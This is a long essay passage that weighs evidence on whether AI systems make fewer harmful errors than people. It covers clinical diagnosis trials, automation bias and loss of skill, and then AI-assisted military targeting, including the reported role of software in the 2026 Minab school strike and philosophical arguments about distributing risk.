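Screening programs are limited to one question about one kind of image, but large language models work with text of any kind and can suggest a diagnosis for almost any patient. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 models on several sets of written cases and then on the records of 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Two experienced doctors read the same records, and two others graded all the answers without knowing whose they were. At triage, when the records contained the least information, the model gave the right diagnosis or one very close to it for 65.8 per cent of patients, compared with 54.4 and 48.1 per cent for the two doctors. By the time patients were admitted, the gap was smaller, with 79.7 per cent for the model and 75.9 and 68.4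 per cent for the doctors.

The medical news service epocrates reports similar results for 76 patients in the version that *Science* published in April 2026. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro praises the paper but calls its press release too optimistic. The study tested second opinions based on written records, and nobody was treating a patient. It did not test questioning and examining patients or choosing what to write down, because somebody had already done that.

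In a later study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), Google's AMIE system questioned 100 patients at a Boston clinic directly, in a chat before they saw a doctor. For 90 per cent of patients, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, which the researchers looked up eight weeks after the appointment. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the doctors', but found the doctors' treatment plans more practical and better value for money. However, the doctors had received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced their diagnoses. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether patients were better off.

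Language models do worse at some tasks. *Evaluation of GPT-5 for Esophageal Cancer Staging Using Fluorodeoxyglucose Positron Emission Tomography* tested how well several models, including GPT-5, could judge from images how far a cancer of the gullet had spread. Physicians correctly assessed the lymph nodes in the chest in 76 per cent of cases, and the models did so in 57 per cent. A hospital that knew only how well models handle written cases would have expected the models to do better than the physicians.

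### A trial that measured patients' health

Penda Health runs private clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years' training instead of a doctor. Its medical records software includes a language model that checks what the officer types and raises an alert if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) examined 39,849 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it, as judged by physicians who reviewed the records.

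In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better with the tool. In 2025 they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 per cent of those whose officers did not. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the tool, but either difference could be due to chance. Reviewers again judged that officers using the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans.

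The trial rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The adjusted estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. Running the model costs about 4 US cents per patient, so if the estimate is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in computing. That would be very good value, but the trial was too small to show that the benefit is real. Detecting a modest effect on rare outcomes such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

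### Why a better adviser may not produce better decisions

Sánchez describes a trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone. Fifty doctors, half of them with access to the model, worked through up to six difficult written cases. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The model could have improved the doctors' answers a great deal, but they made little use of it.

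*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on many kinds of task and found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

Other studies have found that doctors and programs do well together. Berz cites research from the Max Planck Society on more than 40,000 diagnoses of 2,100 written cases, in which groups made up of doctors and programs were more accurate than groups of either alone. The researchers pooled diagnoses that doctors and programs had made separately, which can cancel out some mistakes because the two tend to make different ones. In the GPT-4 trial, by contrast, each doctor had to decide when to believe the model, and may have judged badly.

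Sánchez suggests that it also matters how easily a doctor can check the advice. A radiologist can look at a spot that a program marks on a scan, but when a language model proposes a rare disease, checking the proposal may take as much thought as working out the diagnosis from scratch. The idea fits the good results in screening, but nobody has tested it directly.

People with less medical knowledge may gain more from a machine's help. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5 per cent of written cases, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without one. One reason may be that students are more willing than doctors to accept the model's answer. If so, they would also be easier to mislead when it is wrong.

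The form of the advice matters too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians given advice did better overall at radiology cases than physicians given none. But when the advice was a standard answer or a list of possible diagnoses, any improvement could have been due to chance.

The Kenyan trial provides the best evidence of how clinicians respond to advice in real consultations. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 serious alerts and rated the advice safe and appropriate in 918 of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the officer's decision was unjustified in 716 cases. Only 82 pieces of advice were neutral or worse, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions were failures to fully follow good advice. If that is typical, patients lose much of the benefit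 of a good program because clinicians don't fully follow its advice.

### Following wrong advice

Clinicians can also trust a program too much. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent.

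Real programs err much less often than this one did, and the radiologists knew that no patient would suffer, so the effect in a hospital may be smaller. Still, the experiment weakens the idea that a human check makes a program safe, because the check often failed when the program was wrong. A study of ten British screening readers and 60 examinations found a similar effect when the program missed cancers. Readers working alone caught a median of 71 per cent of these cancers, but only 39 per cent when they could see the program's output.

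Training may not be enough to prevent this. In another trial, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI worked with a language model. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. In a separate experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

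So clinicians reject good advice in some settings and accept bad advice in others. Telling them to trust the program more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other. They need a way to tell good advice from bad, such as the warnings about unusual patients that Berz recommends.

### Loss of skill

A doctor who gets used to a program may become worse at working without it. The best-known evidence, which Sánchez also reviews, is a 2025 study of four Polish colonoscopy centres. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced a program. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after.

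The study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed in the later months, or the doctors may have used the program for the patients most likely to have adenomas. Sánchez searched the literature in mid-2026 and found no other study that directly measured loss of skill, so it isn't known whether the effect lasts or occurs in other specialties.

Even if the loss is real, it may be smaller than the benefit. As a rough illustration, suppose a program raises a doctor's detection rate by 14 percentage points when she uses it, as in the colonoscopy trial, and her rate without it falls by 6 points. She then finds adenomas in more patients overall if she uses the program in more than 3 out of 10 procedures. The loss matters more for a doctor who moves to a hospital without the program, or when a computer failure leaves a whole region without it.

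### Programs that fail in new places

A program's accuracy in one hospital may not carry over to another. Kelly and colleagues also ran Google's program alongside normal screening at 12 London sites, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had used scans from 2016 to set the threshold at which it flagged a scan. In 2023, it at first flagged 11 to 12 per cent of women for recall, while the first human readers recalled 4 to 5 per cent. Anyone who had relied on the published accuracy figures would have recalled far too many women. The researchers reset the threshold after a few weeks.

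*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* estimates how much the accuracy of programs working alone varies between settings. It uses a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen scan with cancer as more suspicious than one without. The average was about 89 per cent, but in a new setting the figure could be anywhere from 73 to 96 per cent. The review concludes that hospitals should test a program locally before using it, and that the evidence does not support replacing radiologists.

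Newer versions don't necessarily solve this. A Norwegian study, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, found that an updated program gave its highest risk score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found, but not to more of the interval cancers, where help would be most valuable.

Some programs can't assess certain patients. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that in Scotland a program helped find 11 cancers in addition to the 106 that routine screening had found among 10,889 women. But it could not read about 10 per cent of examinations, so the service would still need people to read those.

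The worst failures are ones that no individual doctor can notice. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic before anyone independent had tested it. The program warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and 88 per cent of its alerts were false.

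It can be just as hard to notice that a program is predicting the wrong thing. One widely used American program chose patients for extra care by predicting how much their treatment would cost. It predicted costs well, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, predicting illness instead of cost raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

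### Machine alone or machine with a doctor

The premise that the machine causes less harm is best supported in breast screening, when a radiologist uses the program. A hospital like those in the Swedish trial has good reason to think it would miss fewer cancers with the program without raising more false alarms. This supports a duty to adopt the program, but not a duty to follow it in every case, because the radiologists in the trial were free to disagree with it.

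The case for letting a screening program decide alone is weaker. The British studies suggest that it would find more cancers than a single human reader but recall more healthy women, and human arbitrators are good at removing false alarms. The program that detects diabetic eye disease does work alone, but its trial measured its accuracy against fixed targets, not against specialists. The trial is therefore a good reason to use the program where no specialist is available, but a weaker reason to use it in place of one.

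For diagnosis from written information, the evidence is nearly the reverse. Models alone have beaten doctors, and in the GPT-4 trial the model alone beat doctors who could consult it. The models tested are now well behind the best ones, so the gap on written cases has probably grown. But a better model won't help doctors much if they still ignore its good advice. None of these studies left a language model in sole charge of patients. To find out whether a doctor's involvement helps or harms patients, researchers would have to let a model diagnose some patients alone, give others a doctor who uses the same model, and compare how the two groups fare.

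## What is known about the accuracy of machine targeting

No public study appears to have compared how many people die wrongly per strike in war when a machine picks the targets and when people do, in similar places and against similar enemies. Testing the claim that machines would wrongly kill fewer people would require that comparison. In 2016 Horowitz explained the lack of evidence by pointing out that autonomous weapons mostly didn't exist yet. Armies now use AI to help pick thousands of targets, but they publish little about the results.

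### What a fair comparison would need

Even counting the dead is hard, because someone has to establish who was in a ruined building, often in territory the attacker doesn't control. The number of civilian deaths is also only a rough measure of wrongful deaths. It includes some deaths that are lawful side effects of an attack on an important target, and it leaves out soldiers wrongfully shot after surrendering.

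Measured accuracy depends as much on the conditions of use as on the method of counting. Arkin wants armies to use autonomous weapons where there are few civilians, and Sparrow thinks the weapons will work best there. If armies take this advice, the weapons will have a better record than human operators partly because they are used in easier conditions, so comparing the two records could be misleading.

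| Place | Strikes by operators | Civilians killed | Strikes by autonomous weapons | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open country | 100 | 1 | 900 | 18 |
| Towns | 900 | 180 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 181 | 1,000 | 48 |

Overall, the autonomous weapons kill about a quarter as many civilians as the operators do. But in open country they kill 2 civilians per 100 strikes, compared with 1 for the operators, and in towns they kill 30, compared with 20. A commander who chose the autonomous weapons because of their lower total would therefore be choosing the option that kills more civilians per strike in either setting.

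An army could avoid some of this by testing its software on recordings of past missions, much as the London hospitals ran Google's program alongside normal screening. Analysts and the software would mark targets in the same footage, and investigators would compare both sets of marks with what was really there. This would be cheap and endanger nobody, but it would test only target recognition, which is one of several things people mean by precision.

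### Aim, identification and the judgement of harm

A weapon has good aim if it hits the point somebody has chosen. Identification is the separate task of determining whether the person or thing at that point is a lawful target. Then somebody has to judge whether the harm to nearby civilians is acceptable, given what the attack would achieve.

Suppose a guided bomb lands within a metre of the middle of a house. If the militants who lived there moved out last year and a family moved in, accurate aim only makes the family's death more certain. If a militant leader is at home with eleven relatives, the strike may be wrong even though the aim and the identification are both correct.

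The best-known figures on aim come from the war in Ukraine, where many small attack drones can now guide themselves over the last stretch. The pilot picks a target on the video feed and the software steers the drone into it, even if jamming has cut the radio link. Kateryna Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report for the think tank CSIS, estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Better aim can also increase the number of people killed by mistake when targets are wrongly chosen.

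Suppose the pilots pick the wrong vehicle one time in ten. At a hit rate of 15 per cent, 100 drones destroy 13 or 14 right vehicles and 1 or 2 wrong ones. At 75 per cent, they destroy 67 or 68 right ones and 7 or 8 wrong ones. The share of hits that are mistakes stays the same because the software doesn't affect which vehicle the pilot picks. If pilots need to destroy only a fixed number of vehicles, the better drone lets them do it with fewer launches and no more mistakes. Bondar's figures are estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial. They are also more than a year old, and both sides in the war keep changing their drones and jamming.

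There is less evidence on identification. The American military's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence and suggests targets. Katrina Manson reported in Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow.

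By those figures the human analysts were clearly better. But image recognition has improved a great deal since, and no newer public comparison seems to exist, so we can't assume they still are. The drop in accuracy in snow is probably the more lasting lesson, because it resembles what happened to screening programs in new hospitals. A single percentage also doesn't distinguish overlooking a tank, which may get soldiers killed, from mistaking a bus for one, which gets the passengers killed. Neither figure measures how well Maven or the soldiers can tell a fighter from a farmer, which is harder.

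No comparable figures exist for judging whether the expected harm is acceptable. A researcher could measure whether a machine predicts the number of civilian deaths better than an officer does, but scoring the judgment itself would require agreement on how many civilian deaths are acceptable for a given target.

### How well people do

The record of human targeting should be easier to establish, since humans have done so much of it. Gross gives yearly figures for American drone strikes in Pakistan, including two sets of figures for civilian deaths in 2008 and 2009. Both sets come from the New America Foundation, a think tank. One is from its online database as it stood in 2014, and the other is from a paper that Peter Bergen and Katherine Tiedemann wrote for it in 2010.

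| Year | Strikes | Civilians killed (database) | Per strike | Civilians killed (2010 paper) | Per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 36 | 28 | 0.8 | 175 | 4.9 |
| 2009 | 54 | 70 | 1.3 | 120 | 2.2 |
| 2010 | 122 | 16 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2011 | 73 | 62 | 0.8 | – | – |
| 2012 | 48 | 5 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 2013 | 27 | 4 or 5 | 0.2 | – | – |

According to the database, the average strike killed more civilians in 2009 than in 2008, but according to the paper it killed less than half as many. The database figures also vary about twelvefold between the worst year and the best, although people were using the same kind of weapon in the same country. If an army had introduced an autonomous weapon in 2010, the fall from 1.3 civilian deaths per strike to 0.1 would have seemed to be due to the machine.

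The law professor Rosa Brooks told a Senate hearing in 2013 that drones allow more precise targeting than manned aircraft, but conceded that there were no precise data on civilian deaths. Gross also cites a finding that only one in seven strikes in Pakistan killed a militant leader, and a warning that the drones' video may not have been good enough to recognise a face. Both are reasons to worry about whether targets were correctly identified, rather than whether the weapons hit them.

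Reporters have sometimes counted civilian deaths more accurately than governments by visiting the places that were bombed. For *The Uncounted* (2017), in the New York Times Magazine, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated air strikes in northern Iraq by the American-led coalition against Islamic State. They found that one in five of the strikes they examined had killed civilians, a rate more than 31 times as high as the coalition acknowledged. In about half of the strikes that killed civilians, they could find no sign of an Islamic State target nearby. The coalition's bombs mostly hit where they were aimed, and people chose the targets.

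The human record is worse than official figures indicate, which helps the case for machines. But the gap also makes those figures a poor basis for comparing humans with machines. If an army investigates its pilots' strikes thoroughly and assumes that its new weapon works, the weapon will seem safer even if it kills more people.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported two American cruise missiles and 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children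 and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, and in March The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the toll at 175 or more.

The school stood next to a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the UN mission rejected the possibility that the missiles hit the school by accident during an attack on the compound. The mission concluded that the United States had targeted the school building itself, and found reasonable grounds to believe that this was a war crime. The press accounts suggest, however, that the people responsible mistook the building for a military site.

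*Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes a satellite image from December 2025 that shows a wall between the school and the compound, and people in front of the school. According to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note about them, but nobody saw it because the military's computer systems didn't share information.

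According to Bloomberg, as reported by EconoTimes, military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guards facility, and the targeting software, Maven, included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts. CNN's sources, cited by The New Arab, said that the targeting platform contained alerts to recheck old intelligence and that people ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

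If these accounts are right, people accepted a recommendation from the software and disregarded a warning in it. Clinicians in the experiments described earlier made both kinds of mistake, though in separate studies. The accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, some of whom may have wanted to protect themselves or their institutions.

In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the people who built the target lists were at fault. The compound was probably on a list that the military had compiled over decades, and reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Albergotti argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search or a closer look at satellite images could have revealed the school. Reuters had found the school in a business directory.

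Most of this fits Bloomberg's later account. People created the false record and failed to correct it. But Albergotti's conclusion that AI was not to blame goes too far if Maven recommended the site and people trusted the recommendation. Software could have found the school in a directory, but only if someone had set it to look.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Former officials quoted by O'Connor likewise say that the AI systems in the campaign largely did what their programmers intended. Both statements may be true, but software that correctly processes a false record can still recommend a school as a target. A test of whether the software works as designed would therefore not have caught the error. The test would also have to include the records and the people who use them.

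### What nobody has established about Minab

By 26 November 2026 the Pentagon had not published its findings, and much about AI's role was still unknown. It isn't clear whether the school would have been attacked on the first day without Maven's recommendation. Reviewers could request a computer comparison of old and new satellite images if something looked odd, but Albergotti could not find out whether anyone had done so.

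Claude's role is also unclear. Claude is a language model made by Anthropic and built into Maven. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti describes a smaller role, in which language models scan and summarise documents, and says they are far from being able to make targeting decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

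No one outside the military knows what human approval of the strike involved. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, and Bloomberg also described Maven as informing a human decision. It would be more useful to know who approved the strike, what they saw and how long they had. A person who looks at the latest image for an hour and a person who clicks through a list have both approved the target, but Asaro would say only the first has made a decision.

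Minab is therefore hard to use as evidence for either side. Nobody has reported that an autonomous weapon selected the school, so we can learn little from it about how such weapons would perform. It does show that a terrible mistake can happen even with a person in the process. The crew of the *Vincennes* had almost no AI when they shot down the airliner, killing 290 people.

One disaster is also weak evidence of how often targeting goes badly wrong, or that it is worse than the alternative. O'Connor reports that the campaign had struck 13,000 targets after a month. If a mistake as bad as Minab happened on average once in 10,000 strikes, there would still be about a 27 per cent chance of getting through 13,000 strikes without one. A campaign without a disaster would therefore be weak evidence that the targeting was safe.

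Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that what matters most is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". An army that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools are making things better or worse. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often result from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and AI that copies the existing process can make this mistake faster. He added that armies rarely ask for features that would prevent civilian harm.

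Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). This is a sensible response to the reported causes. It is also much easier to defend than automatic target selection, which can kill children if the software mistakenly recommends striking a school. Verification software that wrongly flags a building as a possible school can delay a strike.

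### When safer strikes become more frequent

Total deaths can rise even when each strike kills fewer people, and the increase in strikes needn't be huge to cancel an improvement. Suppose an army carries out 300 strikes a year and wrongly kills 150 people, or 0.5 per strike. If a new system cuts that rate by 40 per cent, to 0.3, but the army carries out two thirds more strikes, or 500 a year, it still wrongly kills 150 people.

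If the rate per strike falls by a share *d*, a rise of *d*/(1 − *d*) in the number of strikes cancels the improvement. A rise of about 11 per cent is enough to cancel a 10 per cent improvement, while cancelling an 80 per cent improvement takes five times as many strikes.

One reason to expect a rise is that states may go to war more readily. In a passage that Riesen quotes on the Blog of the APA, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017) argue that "democratically unchecked military operations will be more and more likely to occur", and that states will more often break the prohibition on using force. Riesen explains that if fewer soldiers die or come home traumatised, a government loses one of its main reasons to avoid war.

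Riesen replies that the same objection applies to remotely piloted drones, so nobody who accepts Strawser's case for drones can raise the objection against autonomous weapons alone. This is an effective reply to Strawser, but someone who rejects both kinds of weapon can ignore it. Riesen's broader reply, described earlier, is that every technology that makes war safer for soldiers raises the same worry. That reply doesn't establish how large the effect is.

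The other reason is that strikes become cheaper and quicker within a war already under way. This would happen even if soldiers were in no danger, so Riesen's replies don't address it. By Bondar's estimates, destroying a vehicle in Ukraine takes about seven ordinary drones but only one or two with automated guidance. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran. By July, Central Command's chief was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

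A higher volume of targets may also push the error rate back up. If 20 reviewers each have ten hours, they can spend two hours on each of 100 targets but only 12 minutes on each of 1,000. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to check that the targets are legitimate, and that mistakes will follow. An army that has used up its best targets may also turn to targets it knows less about.

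More strikes do not always mean more civilian deaths. In Pakistan, the number of strikes more than doubled from 2009 to 2010, while civilian deaths, by the database's count, fell by more than three quarters. More strikes can also replace something worse, such as shelling a town, or they might end a war sooner. The war on Iran, however, was still going on nearly nine months after it began, and Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

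The number of strikes matters more to a defence ministry than to a commander. Article 57 requires a commander who has already decided to attack a command post to compare the weapons available for that attack, and the comparison does not include the number of future attacks. A ministry deciding whether to buy the weapon is choosing for all future attacks. It could protect the improvement by limiting how many targets its staff may approve in a day, but it would lose much of the speed that armies buy these systems for.

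## Whether a better average justifies the risk to each person

Even if a machine wrongly kills fewer people on average, the people it kills may not be those who would have died otherwise. If a new targeting system saves ten people in one district and kills two in another, the families of those two may ask why their relatives had to die to bring the total down. Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons, but they don't think saving lives overall is enough to justify them. They try to show that an army could also justify the weapons to each person it endangers.

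### Four policies

In one thought experiment, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so about 40 will die if nobody intervenes. A government could choose among four policies, E to H. The philosopher James Lenman devised E and F, and Simpson and Müller added G and H.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
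| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

F saves nine more people than E. But it exposes a million people to five times their original risk, so about ten of them will die instead of two. The only justification the government can give those million people is that others are safer.

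Lenman (2008), in *Contractualism and risk imposition*, derives the Precaution Thesis from the contrast between E and F. As Simpson and Müller report it, people who put others at risk must take all reasonable precautions against harming them, and must do so in a way they could justify to each person by that person's own reasons. The thesis belongs to contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is permissible only if it follows from principles nobody could reasonably reject. Simpson and Müller think that anyone who refuses to settle moral questions just by adding up welfare should accept the thesis.

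F fails because the government can't justify it to the million. G passes if H is unavailable, because it lowers everyone's risk, and even the less fortunate 10 million are as safe as they would be under E. They could reasonably prefer H, which leads to the same number of deaths and shares the risk equally, so the government must choose H if it can. If it can't, rejecting G for being unequal would only keep people in danger. Simpson and Müller point out that a rule against reducing anyone's risk unless you can reduce everyone's would have forbidden Oskar Schindler's rescues.

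### Why they compare war with machines to G

Suppose country B sends robots to fight in country A. B's soldiers are safe, while A's civilians face a new risk that they never agreed to and don't seem to benefit from. Simpson and Müller compare this objection to a complaint about cars in a world where only toads can drive and the other animals have to walk. If B has simply moved risk from its soldiers to A's civilians, it seems no wrongful killing by a robot could be acceptable.

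They reply that the objection uses the wrong baseline. Without robots, B would attack with human soldiers, who also kill civilians. A's civilians benefit if their risk of unjust death is lower from a force that includes autonomous weapons than from an all-human one. Similarly, a dam might burst, but the villagers below are better off if a burst is less likely to drown them than floods would be without the dam.

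B's soldiers are then like the people whose risk G removes, and A's civilians are like those whose risk it halves. Simpson and Müller think nothing like H is available, because the technology takes soldiers out of danger but can't do the same for civilians. They set two conditions for the weapons:

- the risk to A's civilians must be lower than it would be from an all-human force;
- it must be as low as is technologically feasible.

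Under the second condition, an army must not settle for a weapon slightly better than soldiers when it could build a much better one. Even then, some civilians might die who have done nothing to lose their right to life. Simpson and Müller say that an army can infringe this right without violating it, as someone might by turning a runaway trolley towards one worker to save five. The comparison is slightly awkward because the one worker was safe until someone turned the trolley, which makes the case more like F than G.

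They conclude only that the weapons are permissible, but the Precaution Thesis also seems to support a duty to use them. If an autonomous weapon would lower every civilian's risk without much sacrifice, using it is a reasonable precaution, and an army that keeps using human-directed missiles has failed to take that precaution.

The comparison with the dam has a weakness, though, because rivers flood whether or not anyone builds a dam, but a government may start a war because it has the weapons. The risk to civilians in that war should be compared with the risk they faced in peacetime. Simpson and Müller acknowledge this worry and treat it as a separate objection. Even in a war that would have happened anyway, an army that strikes more often can fail the first condition although each strike is safer, because r₁ and r₂ are risks from military operations as a whole.

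Something like H may well also be available. Soldiers could accompany the robots and check targets from close by, which would put some of the risk back on B's side and might reduce A's. Walzer would probably say soldiers owe this to civilians. The second condition concerns only what is technologically feasible, so it doesn't settle whether B must endanger its own soldiers to lower r₂ further.

### Civilians whom the machine endangers more

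Simpson and Müller treat A's civilians as one group with one level of risk. If the machine lowers the average risk but raises it for some civilians, the case is like F.

*Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) describes two ways military AI could endanger certain civilians. The software may mistake them for fighters. If its developers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of an enemy, it will endanger migrant workers who commonly use them, and if they treat groups of armed men as targets, it will endanger hunters. The software may also fail to detect some civilians. If it was trained on few images of wheelchairs, it may leave out wheelchair users when it estimates how many civilians are near a target.

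Bruun and Bo's article summarises a longer report by their employer, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), titled *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*. They note that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 per cent in peacetime to 30 per cent during a conflict, so software trained on pre-war data may become less accurate as the war goes on. Experts at a SIPRI workshop also considered a weapon designed to spare anyone who raises both arms above the head. Such a weapon might attack people who surrender with a different gesture.

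These examples are hypothetical, and nobody has published figures on how often such mistakes happen. Soldiers can also mistake a hunter for a fighter, so what matters is whether the software puts the hunter in more danger than soldiers do.

Suppose a million civilians live in a war zone, and 50,000 of them are migrant workers. A human-directed force would wrongly kill 1 in 10,000 civilians, or 100 people, including 5 migrant workers. Autonomous weapons would wrongly kill 1 in 2,500 migrant workers and 1 in 25,000 of the other civilians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 58, but deaths among migrant workers would rise from 5 to 20.

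The weapons meet the first condition if it applies to civilians as a whole, but not if it applies to each group separately. Since the Precaution Thesis requires the army to justify the risk to each person, Simpson and Müller seem committed to applying the condition to each group.

Taken to the extreme, however, the stricter version would forbid almost any change of weapon, because someone's risk is always likely to rise a little. It would be hard to defend accepting 42 more deaths to spare one family a rise of a hundredth in its risk. Migrant workers have a much stronger complaint because their risk has quadrupled. Their complaint is stronger still if the army could have removed phone cards from the software's criteria, since the army has then also failed the second condition.

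The law of war may support them. According to SIPRI, the duty to take constant care to spare civilians arguably requires armies to consider differences in age, sex, ethnicity and disability, so that every group is equally protected. A separate rule prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race, religion or sex. It clearly covers prisoners, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers the choice of targets.

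### Patients the program serves worse

Berz raises the same problem in medicine. A program trained on few patients from racial minorities or with rare conditions may misdiagnose them more often while diagnosing most people better. She objects that relying on its overall accuracy would mean that "the few are sacrificed for the many".

Suppose 1,000 patients have skin cancer. The program's training data represent 900 of them well and the other 100 poorly. Doctors miss 20 per cent of the cancers in each group. The program misses 10 per cent in the first group and 35 per cent in the second. It raises as many false alarms as the doctors.

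| Who decides | Missed among the 900 | Missed among the 100 | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors for everyone | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Program for everyone | 90 | 35 | 125 |
| Program for the 900, doctors for the 100 | 90 | 20 | 110 |

Using the program for everyone prevents 75 missed cancers in total but causes 15 more in the minority. This resembles a case of F, but the last row is better still and leaves nobody worse off than under the doctors. When a hospital can tell the two groups apart, the minority's extra missed cancers benefit nobody, so even a hospital that cared only about the total would keep doctors for the 100.

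### Whether to use the program for some groups only

Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, defend this approach in some cases. Their first example is a University of Cambridge program that predicts how breast cancer patients will do on different treatments. The researchers used data from almost a million women and left out men, who get the disease about a hundredth as often. Vandersluis and Savulescu think this was right because men are no worse off than before, and the program might have misled them. They add that delaying it for everyone would have denied women the benefit just to keep the sexes equal.

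Skin cancer is a harder case. There is less data about people with dark skin partly because melanoma is rarer among them, but injustice in medicine may also be partly responsible. In the data Google used to develop the model behind its DermAssist app, only 46 of 16,530 training samples and 1 of 4,146 validation samples came from people with the darkest of six skin types. (Google says it gathered more data before launch.) Vandersluis and Savulescu say that such an app should be available to everyone if it helps dark-skinned patients overall, even if it gives them more false alarms, as long as it reports its accuracy for each group. If the app would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, Vandersluis and Savulescu see a strong argument for offering it only to light-skinned patients. They say the excluded patients should then get additional services, and researchers should urgently collect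 the missing data.

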